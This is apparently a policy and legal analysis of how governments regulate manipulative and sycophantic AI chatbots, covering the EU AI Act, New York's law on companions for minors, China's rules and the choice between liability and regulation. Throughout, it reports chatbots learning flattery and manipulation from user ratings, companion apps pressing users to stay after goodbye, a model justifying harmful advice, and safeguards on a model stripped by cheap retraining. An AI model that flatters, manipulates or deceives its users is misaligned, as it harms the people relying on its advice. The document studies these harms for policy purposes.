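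Kolt's second reason is that developers bear only a fraction of the harm. In his example, an AI coding tool produces code with security holes. The programmers who use it do worse work, but the people who later use the software suffer most, and they may never have heard of the tool. They would struggle to trace their losses to its developer, and a court might blame the programmers for failing to check the code. Each loss may also be too small to sue over, even if the total is enormous. Kolt compares this with carbon emissions, which likewise harm people other than the polluter. The programmers put little pressure on developers to improve, because they often cannot judge how secure the code is and so will not pay more for a safer tool.

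Kolt is mainly concerned with rare, large-scale disasters, and only part of his account applies to everyday manipulation. His points about the race and customers' inability to judge safety apply directly. His point about third parties is weaker here, because the man who stops taking his blood-pressure tablets is himself the customer. Third parties do suffer in some cases, such as the person who never gets an apology or an electorate that has absorbed false claims. But intervention can be justified even when they don't, because a market also fails when the customer bears all the harm and never connects it with the product.

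### Whether reputation restrains companies

Companies have their own reasons to avoid a scandal. In *Why, Robot?*, a commentary for the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, Hagemann (2016) expected industry to solve many of AI's problems better than regulators would, and pointed to plans by IBM, Alphabet and others to police themselves through a consortium. Two later decisions are better evidence that companies can show restraint while competing with rivals. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) recounts that Anthropic declined that year to make its Mythos model generally available because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous.

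In both cases, however, the company knew about the danger. Users had noticed the flattery, and Anthropic had recognised what Mythos could do. Concern for their reputation gives companies a reason to fix faults that people notice, so it may well restrain the crudest companion apps, whose clinging messages made people angry. It does much less to prevent bad recommendations that seem sound for ten years.

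Competition can make the problem worse. People preferred flattering advice in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so a company that offers franker advice starts at a disadvantage. It could advertise its honesty, but customers would need some way to check the claim. According to the Brookings summary of *A model of behavioral manipulation*, several competing platforms might not manipulate less than a single platform would. The outcome may depend on how aware consumers are that manipulation is possible.

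### Laws that already forbid deception

If existing law already covers the problem, a new law adds costs without adding protection. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, with no exemption for AI. In comments to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces Section 5, Sayyed (2026) cites actions over misleading claims about AI products against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, gave Congress a longer list of existing legal tools, including civil rights law, product recalls and the law on defective products. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, concludes in its 2025 comments to the White House science office that such general laws already address most AI-related harms.

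The four cases concerned companies' claims about their products. It is less clear how far the law covers what a product tells its user in conversation. The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would partly answer this. Under the proposal, a company that steers a model away from correct answers without telling users may be deceiving them. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), this is because companies have marketed their systems as giving the most reliable answer possible within technical and resource constraints.

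An outdated tax deadline that results from those constraints would not break such a promise, but training a model to please its users might. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies check whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives their models are designed to optimise. A developer that advertises accuracy but trains on thumbs-up ratings might fail that check.

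But the FTC aims the proposal at companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes, whereas developers use thumbs-up ratings for commercial purposes. It was also still a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed. Companies therefore face some legal risk for manipulative AI under existing law, but it is still uncertain whether that law covers manipulation they neither intended nor noticed.

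### Regulating the technology or its uses

General consumer law and most rules for particular industries apply once somebody sells or uses a product. Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should also regulate AI as a technology, beginning with research and development. They say AI differs from earlier inventions in several ways. Models acquire abilities in training that their developers did not plan, and their internal workings are largely unreadable. People can copy them easily, and the systems increasingly act on their own. Nobody has yet found a way to ensure that a system that pursues its goal efficiently also respects human values.

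Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates how little control a developer may keep over a model. Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training a model with safeguards against dangerous requests. Researchers removed the safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

The case for early rules is simpler for manipulation. The developer decides to train on thumbs-up ratings before anyone knows whether an insurer, a school or a companion app will use the model. A rule for insurers would bind companies that cannot change the training, and legislators would need separate rules for schools and companion apps. But the use also matters, because praise that is harmless in a role-playing game may be dangerous in an answer about medication, and a deployer's instructions can change how a model behaves.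 Arbel and colleagues therefore want regulation of the technology to go beyond rules for specific applications. They also recommend precaution because the risks they consider extend to human extinction, but the risk of flattery alone would not justify such a broad conclusion.

### Adults who like flattery

Many people knowingly choose pleasant untruths, such as horoscopes or a fitness trainer's constant praise. A lonely man may prefer a warm chatbot to a frank one and understand the difference. A regulator who takes it away imposes her own preference on him. Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, expects new state laws on chatbots to limit people's options as well as competition and innovation.

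This objection is right about people who know what they are choosing. Under Tarsney's definition, someone who would still want the flattery after learning how it works and what it does to him is not being manipulated. But many users have made no such choice. They asked for advice and may mistake flattery for an impartial opinion, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want, since participants in the companion experiment stayed to answer manipulative messages after saying goodbye.

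An adult's consent also does not cover a child who uses the same app, or the friend who is owed an apology. The objection therefore narrows the case for intervention without defeating it. It is hard to object to a flattering mode that an adult deliberately switches on, but easier to object to the same flattery in the standard version of an assistant that answers medical questions.

### Waiting for better evidence

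In 2016, when his examples of everyday AI were Siri and the Amazon Echo, Hagemann urged regulators to avoid "preemptive regulation that attempts to address unsubstantiated harm scenarios". ICLE makes an updated version of this argument, which it calls *strategic forbearance*. It says governments should apply existing laws, collect evidence, and hold back new mandates until they know more. A rule written without that knowledge may forbid useful products and miss harmful ones, and companies can't recover the money they spend complying with it. Waiting preserves the chance to write a better rule, and economists call the value of that chance *option value*.

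The evidence on manipulation is incomplete, since experiments have measured influence much better than lasting harm in ordinary use. But waiting has value only if it helps the government learn whether a rule is needed. Suppose a rule costs £30 million to introduce, and there is a 40 per cent chance that manipulation is common enough to cause £100 million of harm, which the rule would prevent. Otherwise, manipulation causes no harm. Introducing the rule now has an expected net benefit of £10 million. If a tenth of any harm occurs during a year's delay, introducing the rule a year later regardless reduces the benefit to £6 million. The benefit rises to £24 million if the government learns during that year whether manipulation is common, and introduces the rule only if it is.

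| Decision | Calculation (£ million) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce the rule now | 0.4 × 100 − 30 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if necessary | 0.4 × (90 − 30) | 24 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and then introduce the rule | 0.4 × 90 − 30 | 6 |

Waiting is the best decision if the year reveals whether manipulation is common, and the worst of the three if it does not.

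ICLE's main precedent is commercial space travel. A 2004 US law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules for human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. ICLE credits this policy with helping a new industry grow and giving the FAA enough flight data to write sound rules. But the FAA oversaw every launch and landing, and operators had to disclose their safety records to passengers and warn them of the risks in writing. A rocket explosion is also an obvious failure. The harm is harder to notice when an assistant talks someone into a poor pension, and the company holds the records that might reveal a pattern.

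The precedent therefore supports a delay during which somebody has a duty to collect evidence. ICLE would partly agree, because it describes forbearance as an active way to gather information and wants agencies to monitor AI in use. Hagemann hoped that AI systems would also provide evidence by explaining their own decisions. That looks less promising after experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which the trained model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

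### What early rules can cost

The remaining objection is that regulation would sacrifice benefits that nobody can yet measure. ICLE gives examples of rules that fitted new technology badly. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car, because safety standards were written for cars with human drivers. The regulator took 15 months to seek public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without having received a decision. In medicine, a program that improves as it processes more scans might need a new review for each improvement, which would in effect keep the less accurate version in use.

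Rules against manipulation could do similar damage. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* warns that conflicting state laws encourage "defensive over-compliance". A developer afraid of being accused of manipulation might stop its assistant from encouraging users to do anything, even quit smoking. Blanket rules could also hurt customers. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, customers gain from the platform's data when a product's superficial appeal fades quickly, so banning the use of that data would leave them worse off in those cases.

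The largest figure in this debate is an estimate, cited by ICLE, from the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank. It estimates that differing state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses bearing at least $200 billion of that. Because the estimate is about privacy laws and the expense of complying with many different versions at once, it supports having one national rule at least as much as having none. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, calls for a clear federal baseline in place of 50 competing regimes.

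The market-failure argument gives governments a reason to act where users discover the harm late or never, the company profits in the meantime, and waiting would produce no evidence. Advice about savings, health and personal conflicts often meets these conditions, while instructions for cancelling a standing order do not. But a government would not necessarily do better than a failing market. ICLE's own test for regulation requires a demonstrated market failure, a suitable instrument, and benefits that exceed the costs. The argument partly meets the first requirement. Whether a ban, a duty to disclose or a duty to compensate meets the other two depends on how each works in practice.

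## What existing bans on manipulative AI forbid

The European Union, New York and China have each adopted rules against manipulation by AI systems. The EU prohibits it in any kind of system, but only where significant harm is likely. New York prohibits chatbots from doing specific things with children, whether or not those things cause harm. China regulates services that offer emotional companionship.

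### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. An authority that wants to enforce it must establish four things:

1. A company has placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. That means they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
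4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), issued two days after the ban began to apply, gives the fullest explanation of these terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But national authorities may well follow them, and *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the same conditions.

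National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, either on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €700 million.

The ban applies to both developers and deployers, but not to research and testing before release. A developer may therefore train a model on thumbs-up ratings, and even teach it manipulative tactics in the laboratory. The ban applies once the developer releases the model, and again to every retrained version. The research exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, so the ban would probably apply to an A/B test on ordinary customers.

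### Tactics that nobody chose

The first draft of the ban mentioned only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament proposed adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without that addition, the ban would not have covered most of the ways a text chatbot could manipulate its users.

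The resulting wording is awkward because "purposefully" suggests that someone must have intended to manipulate, while "the objective, or the effect" suggests that intent isn't required. The European Commission resolves this by attaching the purpose to the technique. A technique is purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. Deceptive techniques are a separate category, which requires only that false or misleading information has the effect of deceiving people.

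On this interpretation, the ban covers manipulation that no human intended. The Commission says a system might learn to manipulate from training data that contains many examples of manipulation, and its guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues on this point. The Commission adds that a model might find manipulative ways to earn approval during reinforcement learning from human feedback, or learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The ban would therefore cover a tactic that the subscription assistant learned from thumbs-up ratings.

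A court could still disagree and interpret "purposefully" to mean that a company must have chosen the technique deliberately, even if it did not intend the resulting distortion. A shop that knowingly installed a false countdown clock would then break the rule, but Klenk's shop owner, whose software kept whichever web page sold more, would not. In its favor, this interpretation still gives the word "effect" a meaning, and the Commission itself says that the ban should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. But this interpretation would exempt the kind of manipulation that training produces most easily, and it would give companies a reason not to find out what their systems had learned.

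The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the developer has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It does not explain how to tell an incidental tactic from a learned one, but training records could help. If a model flattered users in 5 per cent of replies before training on ratings and 20 per cent afterwards, it would be hard to call the flattery incidental.

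### An impaired decision

Influence counts as material distortion only if it is substantial and goes beyond lawful persuasion. The European Commission regards a decision as informed if the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may be affecting her behaviour. Few chatbot users could meet the last requirement, so a strict authority would find many decisions uninformed. Personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a system that is open about its aims and gives accurate, relevant information usually falls outside the ban.

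An authority does not have to prove that anyone changed their mind, only that the technique is capable of distorting a decision, as in EU consumer law. The Court of Justice has held, in a consumer case, that accurate information can mislead through the way a company presents it. That ruling makes it easier to apply the ban to a sales pitch that truthfully mentions a fund's award but leaves out a better one.

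The usual benchmark is an average member of the group that the system affects. That would be a poor test for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which put only 2 per cent of its users at risk. The Commission allows authorities to take the perspective of specific individuals instead where manipulation is highly personalised. To do so, an authority would need to obtain the affected people's conversations or imitate such people in its own tests.

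### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission's factors for judging whether it is significant include its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. A companion app may act humanlike to keep people engaged, unless this is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

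The number of victims counts, but the effect on each individual must be significant. Suppose an assistant manipulates a million customers into buying a €60 upgrade that they don't need. They lose €60 million in total, but no single customer suffers significant harm, so the ban probably does not apply. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older consumer law, has no such threshold and could cover the case. Each customer's loss would be too small to sue over, which is a problem Kolt describes.

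In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise to excess without rest or water, which could cause some of them to have heart attacks. Although the developer intended to promote healthy habits, it violates the ban if people could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and it took no adequate measures to prevent this. Harm from outside causes that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen does not count against it.

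In practice, much depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer that trained on user ratings in 2022 might have argued that it could not foresee the result. That argument is much weaker since the experiments with simulated users and OpenAI's public account of its GPT-4o update.

### Exploited vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It has the same requirements of distortion and significant harm, but an authority need not show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may already have difficulty making one. One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that offers children digital rewards for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

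The list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is closed, and it includes neither gullibility nor loneliness, since anyone can be lonely. The profiles in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, would therefore not be enough to apply that provision. An authority would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) instead.

This ban does not require intention either, but the system must exploit the vulnerability. The Commission would apply the ban to a chatbot that identifies discontent among its migrant users and pushes them towards extremism. It would not automatically apply it to a system that treats poorer people worse because of biased training data. That changes if the company knows that the system discriminates unlawfully and that this is likely to cause significant harm, but does not correct it.

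### A flattering reply and a wrong one

Suppose a 61-year-old customer tells the subscription assistant that he has €40,000 in retirement savings and likes the insurer's own fund. The assistant praises his instinct for a good investment and does not mention a similar fund with lower fees. He invests the full €40,000 in the insurer's fund. If the cheaper fund grows by 5 per cent a year after fees and the insurer's by 3.5 per cent, he will have about €8,700 less after ten years.

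The ban can apply to both the developer, which released the assistant, and the insurer, which uses it. If training on ratings made such praise more common, the praise is a learned technique under the Commission's interpretation. The customer did not know about the alternative or what had shaped the praise, so his decision was poorly informed. The insurer will reply that he already liked the fund and that companies have always praised their customers. The authority would have to show that the assistant's reply was at least capable of tipping his decision. A loss of €8,700 in retirement savings is probably significant. Without a test for sycophancy or a safeguard in financial conversations, the developer would have a weak defence.

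Another customer asks whether she can take a painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets. The assistant wrongly tells her that the combination is safe, and she ends up in hospital. The harm is significant, and she would not have taken the painkiller without the answer. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on whether a mistake counts as a deceptive technique.

According to the European Commission, a system that incidentally presents false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if the developer has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and nobody intends or uses the system for sensitive matters such as health, education or elections. The assistant doesn't meet the last condition because the insurer sells it for health questions. Even so, not every medical error is a deceptive technique, and a single unexplained mistake would probably remain outside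 the ban. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if training had taught the assistant to sound certain because customers gave hesitant answers lower ratings. Training would then have produced the false confidence that made her believe the error, although the error itself would still be accidental.

### New York's list

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) names twelve features that companies may not offer to users under 18. They include output that:

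- suggests that the chatbot is human, alive or capable of human emotions
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- presents opinions as the chatbot's own, or makes emotional appeals
- flatters the user or is sycophantic
- raises the user's emotions beyond what a direct answer requires
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
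- puts engagement above the chatbot's own safety guardrails.

The law also prohibits a chatbot from deceiving children about whether it is a machine, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, or producing sexual material. It may not use health or personal information that a child shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The attorney general may prohibit other features that simulate companionship or deceive children.

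Despite its title, the law covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and adapts its replies, not just companion apps. It exempts tools for a company's internal use, but it exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. The subscription assistant would be covered because it answers questions about rashes and loans as well as the insurer's products. The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever provides the chatbot to the user, which here is the insurer. A separate developer whose training produced the flattery appears to have no direct duty.

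Operators must check ages and cannot rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* explains that companies must apply the restrictions to anyone they have not confirmed is an adult. But the law defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows to be under 18. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) suggests that a company with a proper age check may therefore have a defence if a child gets around it.

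The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation, award damages, make the company hand over its profits and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The court can also order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it, which could cost a developer far more than the penalty. The law does not define what counts as one violation. Penalties for a thousand affected children could reach $25 million if each child counts as one violation, and many times that if each flattering message does. The law gives families no express right to sue.

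### Where praise becomes flattery

The law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Telling a 15-year-old "What a thoughtful question" before answering her correctly appears to be illegal, although it does her no harm. "Your second paragraph is clear" is ordinary feedback if the paragraph is clear, so an inspector would have to assess the essay to decide whether the comment was flattery.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, made this criticism more generally, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC also objected to vague language and warned against cutting children off from tools that help them learn.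 Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and a definition of flattery with worked examples would answer part of the criticism.

The 12-hour limit is precise, but it can also put users in danger. It removes information that an assistant could use to work out who is vulnerable, but it also means that an assistant that learned about a girl's nut allergy on Monday is not allowed to use that information when she asks for a recipe on Tuesday. A rule about how the assistant uses health information would prevent manipulation without creating this danger, although it would be harder to check.

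### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it (pre-emption). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to the Associated Press, while Congress has done little to regulate it. His warning does not repeal state law, and overriding New York's list would take either a statute from Congress or a conflicting rule from a federal agency acting within the powers Congress has given it. Opponents could also ask a court to strike the list down.

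At the end of November, El Cronista still reported that the law would take effect on 1 January. In the longer term, the risk to New York's law is a national standard of the kind that Marar and other critics of differing state rules want. Such a standard could extend the list to the whole country or replace it with something much weaker. Meanwhile, Gluck expects that New York's law and a California law based on risk assessments and audits could both serve as models for other states when legislatures meet again in 2027.

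### China's rules on emotional services

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. It was unclear from the government's late 2025 draft whether this meant companion apps or virtually all chatbots (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final version excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research. The law firm Latham & Watkins' summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), describes the duties article by article.

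Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. It also forbids emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Other articles bar providers from offering virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18. They also require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it from prolonging the conversation, which rules out the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on companion apps. Providers also need separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from conversations.

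A provider must submit a safety assessment before it launches such a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that it has done so. Fines are much smaller than the EU's and cannot exceed 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For a large company, the greater threat is that regulators can order it to stop the service.

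The rules have critics in China too. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese paper on regulating these services more precisely, argue that the definitions need work and that the criterion for identifying vulnerable groups is too simple. They want it to include a person's mental state, which would protect an adult in a crisis who is neither young nor old. Article 8 also has a drawback for other countries that might copy it, because it combines protection against manipulation with political censorship by prohibiting content that violates "socialist core values".

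*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compared China's draft with earlier laws in New York and California. Xin concluded that the American laws treated AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what relationship they wanted with it, except in extreme cases such as suicide, while China tried to shape the design of the service. New York's new law doesn't fit that description, at least for children, because it regulates even ordinary behavior such as compliments.

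### A harm threshold or a list

The table applies the three sets of rules to the same conduct. Its entries are only the most likely results, because much depends on the facts and on how authorities interpret the terms.

| Conduct | EU, Article 5 | New York, users under 18 | China, emotional services only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that costs a user thousands | Banned if the company took no adequate precautions | Banned | Banned if it manipulates the user's emotions |
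| "What a thoughtful question" before a correct answer | Allowed | Banned | Allowed unless excessive |
| "I exist solely for you" after a goodbye | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Banned | Banned |
| "One more thing" after a goodbye | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Unclear | Banned |
| An accidental error, stated confidently | Usually allowed | Not on the list | Not specifically banned |

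New York's list is easier to enforce in one respect, because an investigator can pose as a 15-year-old, save the conversation and point to the sentence that breaks the law. Under Article 5, the investigator must also show that significant harm is likely, and researchers have hardly measured lasting harm from ordinary chatbot use. Companies can also test for listed features before release more easily than they can predict harm.

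But a list covers only the tactics its drafters thought of, and they think of blatant ones first. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the tactic that kept people longest was promising one more thing, which involves no obvious emotional appeal or claim to a relationship. A model trained to keep children talking while avoiding the listed features could learn to send such messages. New York's attorney general can add features to the list, but only after somebody has noticed them. China's rule on leaving a conversation avoids this problem because it prohibits the result, whatever words the chatbot uses.

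The EU's general standard can cover tactics that nobody has yet described, and it does not ban harmless compliments. It also protects adults, unlike New York's list. Its threshold works best when manipulation leads to a single serious loss, such as a bad pension decision, because an authority can then quantify the harm. It works less well for small losses spread over many people, or for dependence that builds over months of pleasant conversation. The companies hold the data on such dependence, and Article 5 alone does not require them to publish it.

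## Arguments for and against command-and-control regulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, New York's list and China's rules on emotional services are all command-and-control regulation. The main alternative is liability, which leaves companies free to choose how they act but makes them pay for the harm they cause. Which works better depends partly on the form of the command.

### Four forms of command

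The table applies each form to the subscription assistant.

| Form | Example | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The assistant must not praise a decision to stop prescribed treatment | Conversations |
| Required design | The developer must not train on users' ratings of health answers | Training records |
| Required result | In a test of 1,000 health conversations, the assistant may endorse a dangerous plan at most five times | Test results |
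| Licence before release | The developer must not release the assistant until an authority has approved evidence that it is safe | The developer's application |

Design requirements are usually the easiest rules to check, but companies can work around them. The developer described in *CharacterFlywheel* stopped training directly on predicted ratings and instead used the predictions to choose training examples. A rule against training on ratings might not cover the second method.

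A rule that requires a result lets the developer choose the cheapest way to achieve it. However, the test for that result is only a proxy for safety, and a developer that trains on published test questions can pass without making the assistant any safer. The authority would have to keep its questions secret and change them often.

A licensing requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer and prevents a release while the authority decides. However, the decision can only be as reliable as the evidence the authority uses. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did well in the company's automated evaluations and A/B test, so an authority that relied on those results would have approved it.

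### When regulation works better than lawsuits

If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take the right amount of care without any instructions. It will try to minimise

x + p(x)h,

where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. This is also the total cost to society. The economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he lists who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

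The case for liability is stronger when the company understands its risks better than the state does and victims notice the harm. Miscommunication often meets both conditions. The developer is best placed to find out which questions its model gets wrong, and a customer who is wrongly told that her daughter is insured will know she was misled when she learns otherwise at the hospital. Victims of manipulation, however, may never find out, and the developer may not know either unless it runs the right tests. Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2008) suggests that regulation may have the advantage when the state must make an effort to uncover harmful behaviour.

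*Ability to pay* matters because a company cannot lose more than it owns. If a companion app with £5 million in assets could cause £50 million of harm, the most it can lose in lawsuits is a tenth of that harm. Insurance could cover the rest, but Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from their corporate policies. The problem applies to both manipulation and miscommunication, since one wrong answer repeated in a million conversations can do as much harm as a manipulative tactic the system has learned. It matters less for individual claims against the largest developers, which can afford to pay them.

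The *chance of a lawsuit* is low for manipulation, because victims may not know they were manipulated or may have lost too little to sue. Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million and would prevent £100 million of harm. If victims recover only a twentieth of their losses, the developer expects to pay £5 million and leaves the safeguard out. Courts could in theory multiply damages by 20 to make up for the missing claims, but they would need to know how many victims never sued. A wrong answer is easier to prove because it appears in the conversation, although small losses deter those victims too.

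*Administrative cost* favours liability when harm is rare, because courts are needed only after harm occurs, while inspectors must also examine harmless systems. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. If an assistant manipulates thousands of people in the same way, one inspection may cost less than thousands of claims. Inspectors would find it much harder, though, to check every subject on which an assistant might make an isolated mistake.

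The four factors therefore support regulation more strongly for manipulation than for miscommunication, but they do not require a choice between regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks information, and liability alone falls short because some companies escape paying. Using both is generally better, since a rule can set a minimum for everyone and the threat of damages gives a company with unusual risks a reason to do more.

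### What a rule can do before harm occurs

The customer who puts his retirement savings into an expensive fund may need ten years to notice the loss. By then the insurer may have replaced the assistant several times, and the customer cannot easily make up the lost growth. A rule that requires the developer to test for flattery in financial advice can protect him before he invests, even if he would never have sued.

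A rule also binds competitors, so a company that makes its assistant more frank is less likely to lose customers to one whose assistant flatters them. A national rule does not bind developers who sell only abroad, and some policymakers argue that a country must drop its safety rules to stay ahead of foreign rivals. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that the security risks of AI require stronger rules. The policymakers' argument is especially weak for consumer manipulation, because a country gains little security from letting insurers' assistants flatter customers.

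Companies also benefit from a clear minimum standard. Under the usual liability rule, negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court considers appropriate. It may not learn what the court expects until years after releasing a system. Shavell explains that companies can take too much care for fear that a court will wrongly find them negligent. A precise rule reduces that fear if meeting it gives the company some protection in court.

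### Rules written with too little knowledge

Regulators usually know less than developers about how a system works and what a safeguard would cost, so they are likely to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. For example, a single confidence threshold for all answers could block useful answers about opening times while allowing unreliable ones about doses of medicine. Developers could set a suitable threshold for each subject, and liability would give them a reason to do so.

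The objection is weaker for manipulation that emerges in training, because the developer did not plan it and may not know about it. An authority can also learn a good deal about a system's behaviour without understanding its internal workings. For example, it could give 20 assistants the same conversations and compare how often they endorse dangerous plans. It would need the training records to find out why one assistant endorses such plans more often than the others.

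Rules can also become outdated. A law that mentions only thumbs-up ratings would not cover a developer that estimated approval from the tone of a user's next message. Legislators can reduce this problem by stating the purpose in the law, leaving the technical details to an agency and setting a date for review. New York's attorney general can already prohibit additional features. But this flexibility makes it harder for companies to predict what the rule will require next year.

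Even a well-informed regulator has to define the conduct it wants to stop. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) observes that many people call for AI regulation but few agree on which harms it should address or how. It examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are each technically and institutionally feasible. Its title compares regulation to AI alignment, since a rule can miss its purpose much as a trained model can. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), warns that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire". It adds that there is no obvious way to turn terms such as "dangerous capabilities" and "fairness" into tests, and that some ways of doing so are not technically feasible.

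The term "manipulative" has the same difficulty. One inspector might count suspicious phrases while another measured how far a reply changed people's behaviour, and they could reach opposite conclusions about the companion's mild but effective "one more thing". But legislators do not need to agree on a general definition of manipulation before writing precise rules for behaviour that is easy to check, such as whether a chatbot ends a conversation when a user asks to leave.

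### A filter that is usually wrong

A poorly designed rule can interfere with far more good conversations than bad ones. In a hypothetical example, a law requires every assistant to run a filter that blocks manipulative conversations. Of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 are manipulative. The filter catches 95 per cent of those (950) and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest (19,980).

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
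|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 flagged conversations, or about 4.5 per cent, are manipulative, so the filter blocks 21 harmless conversations for each manipulative one. Harmless conversations are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than the manipulative ones do. Halving that error rate to 1 per cent would raise the manipulative share only to about 9 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a thousand.

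The filter's flags are more often correct if the law requires it only where manipulation is concentrated. Suppose 50,000 of the conversations are about health or money, including 800 of the manipulative ones. The same filter would correctly flag 760 of them and wrongly flag 984, so about 44 per cent of its flags would be correct. It would miss 240 manipulative conversations, including the 200 on other subjects.

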